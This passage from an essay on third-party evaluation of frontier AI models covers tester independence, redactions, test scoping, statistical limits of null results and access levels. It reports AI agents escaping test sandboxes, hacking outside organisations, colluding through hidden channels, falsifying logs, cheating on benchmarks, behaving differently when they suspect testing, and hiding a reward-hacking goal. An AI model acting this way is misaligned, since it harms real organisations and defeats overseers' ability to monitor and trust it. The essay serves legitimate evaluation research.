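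Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can seek redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The committee gets the complete, unredacted findings.

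The bar on internal-only models is the more serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on the released models but miss frequent deception in the internal one. Its public report would cover only the released models. Readers who knew the terms would realize that findings had been left out, but not whether those findings were reassuring or alarming. The committee would know the findings and could act on them, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

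### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies picked their own testers. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR was an unsurprising choice because it had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. A good working relationship is a sensible qualification for a job that involves trade secrets, but a tester can earn one either by doing excellent work or by being easy to get on with, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

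The search model in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of tester matters. Suppose half the available testers are like the one who finds an existing flaw 80% of the time, half are like the one who finds it 33% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that a flaw exists. If someone picks a tester at random and she finds nothing, there is still a 30% chance that the flaw exists. If the developer can tell the testers apart and picks one of the weaker ones, the chance is still 40% after she finds nothing.

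Payment varies more. METR refuses payment from developers and raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to go easy on a developer, but not every reason, because evaluators also value access to unreleased models, and presumably so do donors who want to see that access used.

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture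 for the evaluation but accepts that pooled or government funding would be better.

Accenture's independence is also open to question because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic counts this as an advantage because Accenture knows how customers use the technology, but Accenture also stands to do better if those customers trust the models. Even if its engineers are honest, its tests are second-party tests, and a clean result from them is weaker evidence than the same result from someone with no money at stake.

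OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money would show that Goodfire values its independence, but its assessments will mostly help OpenAI find and fix problems, and do less to inform the public.

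### Access by consent

An evaluator who works by invitation, even a government, can't continue if the invitation lapses. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision caused concern within the British government. A year earlier, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences in response to what they found.

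The timing looked bad because a few weeks before, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, the previous model, took 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. It found no real-world harm.

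Anthropic gave no public reason, and the evidence doesn't show that it was punishing the institute for an embarrassing result. It had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the incident while it tightened containment, and only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 had the same restriction, and the institute still tested it. The British government said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

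Whatever the reason, the institute could not insist on testing the model. It could still examine the model later if Anthropic agreed, but by then it would be too late to fix a problem before anyone used the product. Other evaluators could also see that a national government had lost the chance to run a test weeks after publishing an unwelcome finding. They might conclude that publishing such findings is risky, even if Anthropic did not intend that message.

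Evaluators inside a company also depend on the employees who explain its systems to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI systems attacked the company Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had asked METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

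OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its phrase "breach of trust". Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Jasmine Wang, the third employee, said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had let her do this for recruiting, and that she had later asked it to stop allowing it. In a joint letter, the three denied foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation.

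OpenAI hasn't disclosed the specific reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and METR was one of the four assessors it signed up in November. But an employee who isn't sure what he may tell an evaluator, and who has just watched a security guard escort a dismissed colleague out of the building, will probably say less.

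### What redaction removed from METR's assessment

Redactions can leave an evaluation's findings largely intact. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it removed some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, said that these removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. METR (2025) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and judged the company's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers. METR wrote each developer a private report, and each developer approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

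METR's next large exercise tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models might advance faster than anyone can check its safety. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

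METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented in a statement reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews; it neither tried the unreleased models itself nor asked to.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They based this partly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. By METR's main calculation, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to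 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public report in August had been milder, acknowledging a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but also that Anthropic had plausibly exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

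This is a fair criticism, although the August statement wasn't false. The figure of 1.97 is less than two, and METR's headline figure covers a later period and all causes of faster progress, not just AI. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple calculation gives AI alone a factor of 1.8. But a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was more confident than it really was that the figure was below two.

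The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the review team, wrote that from her reading of the assessment, the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

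METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice about redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

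Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. The commercial motive is obvious, but there is also a safety argument, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for achieving it could increase the danger.

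Readers can't check how METR reached its answer. The published benchmark analysis is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, depending on the method. METR's judgment that the true figure is probably around two also drew on evidence that the public can't see. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". News coverage mostly ignored the range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opened with the statement that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

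Still, the redactions evidently did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion, and METR used its right to disclose them to tell readers how much was missing. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its embedded programme and promised narrow redactions. Future reports will show whether Anthropic keeps that promise or again removes most of the key evidence.

In September, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) had raised a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard, precise safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. She thinks nobody can develop good safety standards while the evidence consists of judgments that others can't inspect. An accountant's signature is useful partly because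 other accountants know roughly what the signer did to justify it, but AI evaluators haven't yet agreed on what they should do. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone else see the evidence without the company's permission.

### The dispute over METR's independence

A month before METR was embedded at Anthropic, Gyges criticised the plan. He argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the legal standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict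 of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

METR's refusal of payment shows that Anthropic isn't buying a favourable opinion, but people can be reluctant to embarrass their friends even without being paid. METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence. Its November assessment criticised the company's public wording and reached a more worrying conclusion about the threshold. This is only one case, though, and social ties might affect which questions a team thinks of asking, which a reader can't see in the report. People who know AI researchers well are also more likely to understand their work, and there aren't many qualified evaluators who have never met anyone at Anthropic.

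The complaint about staffing is hard to dispute. A small team spent roughly 27 person-weeks on the November assessment, which covered one question about one company. Six people can do more than that, but they can't follow everything a leading developer does.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor has legal powers, and the bank can't make him leave. METR has never claimed such powers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Amodei, not METR, drew the comparison with banks. But Gyges goes beyond the evidence in concluding that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Employee-like access for six outsiders is more than most developers have offered, and a company could accept the arrangement sincerely while also hoping that it makes regulation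 seem less urgent.

Evaluators mainly respond to such doubts by publishing the conditions they worked under. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions for an evaluator's work, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If many evaluators describe their terms in the same way, readers can compare them and notice, for example, that one developer approves every tester while another does not. Disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust a report and may embarrass a developer into offering better terms next time, but it doesn't loosen any of the current restrictions.

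### Paying or assigning testers from a common pool

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and it prefers pooled or government money. Developers or a government could pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. In a stricter version, whoever runs the fund would also assign evaluators to companies. Gujarat's reformers combined central payment with random assignment, and auditors' false reports of compliance fell steeply.

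Pooled payment alone would stop a tester's fee from depending on the developer's satisfaction, but a developer that still chose its testers could avoid anyone who had caused it trouble. If testers were assigned by lot, they would lose no future work by writing a damaging report. In the search model, removing a contractor's fear of losing work raises her chance of finding an existing flaw from 33% to 80%.

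Assigning testers by lot would be harder for AI than for industrial pollution, because there are far fewer testers and they are less alike. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, while Transluce is reviewing a company's own tests, so it would make little sense to draw one by lot to do the other's job. A fund could draw lots among the groups qualified for a particular question, but for some questions there might be only one or two. The fund would also need to vet people for security and check that an evaluator doesn't work for a rival developer.

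A pool would also leave developers with some of their power. METR is already funded by donors, so it has most of what pooled payment would provide, and Anthropic could still redact its evidence. The UK institute is publicly funded and still missed its test of Mythos 5.1. A developer that disliked its assigned tester could leave the pool unless someone had the legal power to make it give the tester access. The Illinois law that will require yearly audits from 2028 is a step in that direction.

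## How a test is scoped and run

The tester and the developer have to agree on the scope of the test, no matter who chooses and pays the tester. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to find out, before launch, whether its AI assistant for customers will reveal one customer's balance to another. The bank and the firm have to settle much the same matters as a leading AI developer and its evaluators.

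### From a claim to a report

The test needs a claim specific enough to be shown false, such as "no customer can get another customer's balance by chatting with the assistant." A claim like "the assistant is secure" is too vague to check.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, lists three purposes for outside tests in a 2025 report on its members' practices. The first is confirmation, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests, review their design or check the reasoning from results to conclusions. The second is robustness, in which outsiders examine the developer's claims with their own methods, including simulated attacks. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or labour the developer lacks. The bank's testers could rerun the bank's own checks, devise new attacks, or send a fraud expert to help the bank's staff write better tests.

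The list is sensible, and the Forum openly names faults a reviewer may find in a developer's reasoning, such as circular arguments and selective use of data. But the items are services to developers, who decide when to call in outsiders and how deeply those outsiders look. The Forum also says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or capacity. A company can therefore truthfully say outside experts took part in its testing even if none checked its conclusions.

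The two sides then have to specify the exact version of the system, including its safeguards and the tools it can use. METR (2026), for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model and to a "railfree" version. Testers often ask for a model with its safeguards off to find out what it can do. They learn little from that version about what an ordinary customer could get out of the model with the safeguards on, or from the protected version about what a thief could do with an unprotected copy. If the bank changes its assistant after the test, the old result may no longer apply.

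The next step is to decide which actions are permitted. The bank might let the testers lie to the assistant but not to bank staff, and give them dummy accounts so that they never touch a real customer's money. If the system being tested is an AI agent, which can act on computers by itself, the tester also has to set boundaries for it.

Time and money limit how much anyone can find. The security-testing company Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, and that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations. In the search model used earlier, a tester with λ = 0.1 and only three days has a 26% chance of finding an existing flaw, however much she would gain by finding it.

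The agreement should also say when to stop and whom to tell. If the bank's testers come across a real customer's data, they should stop at once and call a named person. Fixing the number of attempts in advance also helps, so that nobody can stop when the results happen to suit them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) halted one of its tests within about an hour of discovering a problem on 28 July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). But OpenAI (2026), which had a model in that test, says the institute did not tell it until 3 August. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees on stop conditions and how quickly testers notify it of incidents.

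Grading severity means judging how much harm a flaw could do and how easily someone could exploit it. An assistant that reveals balances to anyone who asks is worse than one that does so once in a thousand attempts by an expert. The two sides should agree on the scale before they see the results, because afterwards the developer will be tempted to play a flaw down and an adverse tester to play it up. They also need to decide whether to grade actual or potential harm. In its July test, UK AISI found no evidence of actual harm but assessed each incident by its potential for harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic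 risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The report should cover all of this, including how many attempts failed and what nobody tried. A reader who learns only that the bank's assistant "passed independent testing" can't tell whether the testers made 30 attempts or 30,000, or whether they tested the version now on the bank's website.

### What a narrow scope leaves out

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific weakness. Some agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and then asked METR and Redwood to investigate the models' behaviour.

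Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
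- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the design of the exercise contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

The investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned repairs would help, all of which were out of scope. These are arguably the most important questions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model.

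The period in scope was also narrow. It ended on 13 July, when the agents lost access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI says they kept compromising its own systems after that. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

The investigators also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the most direct kind of experiment, which was to rerun the model with different instructions and find out what would have made it stop. The investigators could only read what it had done. Goyal and colleagues cite these limits as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have, and point out that this was the only external investigation.

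The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

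OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the exercises, but after the investigation METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and many of the agents had been given such targets. They had worked out what answer to submit, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not getting it in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

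Extra time improved these findings. The investigation was originally planned for two days on site. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the number of transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising hundreds of others. They had previously thought it meant a phase of some project.

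Six days was far too short for three people to read the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, do most of the reading. METR says the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that the team could not rule out deliberate deception.

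METR also acknowledges being "consciously aware" that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this affected some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. A hostile investigator would not have had this worry, but OpenAI probably would not have given such an investigator the 1,300 unredacted transcripts it gave METR.

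### What a loose boundary permits

UK AISI had problems for a different reason. In its July test, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute authorised them to attack only those networks. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would, but did not tell them what else they could or couldn't do online. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told this.

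The result was the 19 unauthorised actions already described. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds. Only 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs did so. In that run, the model used real outside accounts and services to try to get into the simulated network, but failed.

The stated boundary of Irregular's tests was clear but false. Anthropic's instructions told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real website's address. When agents struggled to reach the simulated company, some attacked the real one.

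Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Meta's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

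| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised target | Three simulated networks | Fictional companies in simulations |
| Internet access | On deliberately | On by mistake |
| Instructions to agents | Networks in scope and some systems out of scope; no limits on internet use | No internet access |
| Discovery | Security monitoring, three days after the test began | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, months after the earliest incidents |
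| Tester's changes | Internet access only with a justification; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable | Written agreement with customers on each set-up; more human review; fresh checks of fictional names |

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised broader monitoring and closer checks on the companies that build its tests. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

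Impossible tasks played a part in the British case, as they had at OpenAI. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed by permitted means. In an earlier test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert, according to UK AISI's work on cheating. But some agents in the July test broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

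People disagree about how much to blame the models. In July, Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because its models had been misinformed about where they were. Irregular likewise doubts that its incident reveals anything notable about a particular model. Yet Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and then talked itself out of it. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

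Later experiments make the innocent explanation harder to accept, at least for Mythos 5. UK AISI's researchers recreated the July test in simulation and reported that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers.

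So clearer instructions would probably have helped, but a tester can't rely on them alone. UK AISI now says that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. But Irregular argues that cutting off the internet altogether can make a test underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who use the internet.

### What a null result shows

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts to get another customer's balance, and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance equal to 5%:

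(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say that the failures put p below 3/n with 95% confidence.

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 1%. At that rate, a million similar attempts by customers or criminals would leak 10,000 balances. The testers would need about three million failures in a row to lower the bound to one in a million.

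A test can easily miss something as rare as the Irregular incidents. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who checked 300 simulations would have a 97% chance of seeing no incidents, and would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every success. If she notices only a fraction s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(ns), so a tester who overlooks half the leaks can claim only a bound of about 2% after 300 apparent failures. This is a practical problem when there are too many transcripts for people to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.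 Anthropic found it in August while preparing data for METR.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The scan picked up all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but by the same arithmetic, four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses about half of all incidents.

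Real attackers' attempts also aren't independent, which is a larger difficulty. They learn from each failure, and once something works they repeat it and tell other people. Suppose there are 1,000 approaches to the bank's assistant, of which 999 never work and one always does. Testers who pick an approach at random each time have a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row. Their bound of 1% would be correct for a random attempt, since the true rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the approach that works will succeed every time after that.

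AI agents can break the assumption in the same way. OpenAI launched its ExploitGym agents as separate attempts, but about 1,200 of them shared what they had learned. In the British test, one agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, where later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left there.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many different adversaries try to break the system. It also warns reviewers against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Taken literally, that warning is too strict, because 300 failed attacks are evidence about the kind of attack the testers tried, though much weaker evidence about what a determined outsider will think of next year.

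### Models that game or recognise tests

These calculations assume that the tester can tell a success from a failure and that the system behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Neither assumption is safe with recent models.

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in half its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. The estimate of its ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating.

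| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

There is a case for each rule, because cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task. Discarding the attempts is a compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model.

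METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the general trend in AI and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's evidence, which an outside test is supposed to check.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report this much cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A test that finds no misbehavior could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that it is better at avoiding detection, an ambiguity the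 bank's testers never have to consider.

A model can be careful in this way only if it suspects that someone is watching. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release tests. However, a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have otherwise.

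Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge then scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic does not say whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for awareness.

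In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the AI researcher peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, an exercise designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added an opening sentence to tell it that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, the previous version, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, the main comparison used a single artificial exercise, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a tester whose set-up looks like a test could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five, and doing more runs would not correct the error.

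A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Mythos 5 went ahead with attacks on real people partly because it had decided that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer could argue that such behaviour is harmless because the model would have acted differently if it had thought the victims were real, but the researchers advise evaluators not to accept this excuse too readily, because the model's reasons for believing in a simulation were often poor.

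Testers can make their exercises more realistic, or run the same exercise with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results, as peralice did. Neither method shows what a model does when it is confident that nobody is testing it. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

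## How much access a tester needs

A tester who can only send a model questions and read its replies can learn a lot about it, but she will miss some flaws however long she keeps trying. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that this kind of access, called black-box access, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Several groups have since tested that claim, with results that depend heavily on what the tester is looking for.

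### The case against relying on black-box access

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. A prompt that produces a failure proves that the failure exists, but if none does, she has only a statistical bound, which covers only the kinds of prompt she thought to try. The extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A tester who never types the phrase will see a well-behaved model.

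She also can't tell which part of a system produced an answer. If the bank's assistant refuses to reveal a balance, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The difference matters if an attacker finds a way past the filter.

A tester with white-box access can question the model, retrain it to look for hidden abilities, and use its gradients, which show how a slight change to each part of the input would alter the output. An attack program can use the gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing.

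A tester with access to a model's internal state can also look for evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to get by chatting. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. The tester could try to train a classifier to guess from the model's internal state whether a user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do it, the model probably has no basis for pandering. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

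Documents and data can reveal other problems. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that they could hardly have detected by prompting the finished models.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That a failure exists; how often certain prompts cause it; unequal treatment of groups | Backdoors with an unknown trigger; abilities the model withholds; whether the model or a filter refused |
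| Grey-box | How close a failed attack came; more precise estimates from fewer queries | Causes that lie in parts of the model she can't see |
| White-box | Failures that gradients or retraining bring out; whether the model represents a particular concept | Anything nobody can yet interpret; problems in the company's other models |
| Outside-the-box | Bad training data; unflattering test results that the developer left out | The model's actual behaviour, unless she can also run it; records the developer withholds |

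Both sides of this debate have had something to gain. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

Outsiders, including hostile testers, can also get some of the benefits of white-box methods without anyone's permission. They can develop attacks on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try them on a closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

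### Looking for planted flaws

One way to test the argument is to plant a flaw in a model and see who can find it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team that could only query the model through its interface did not.

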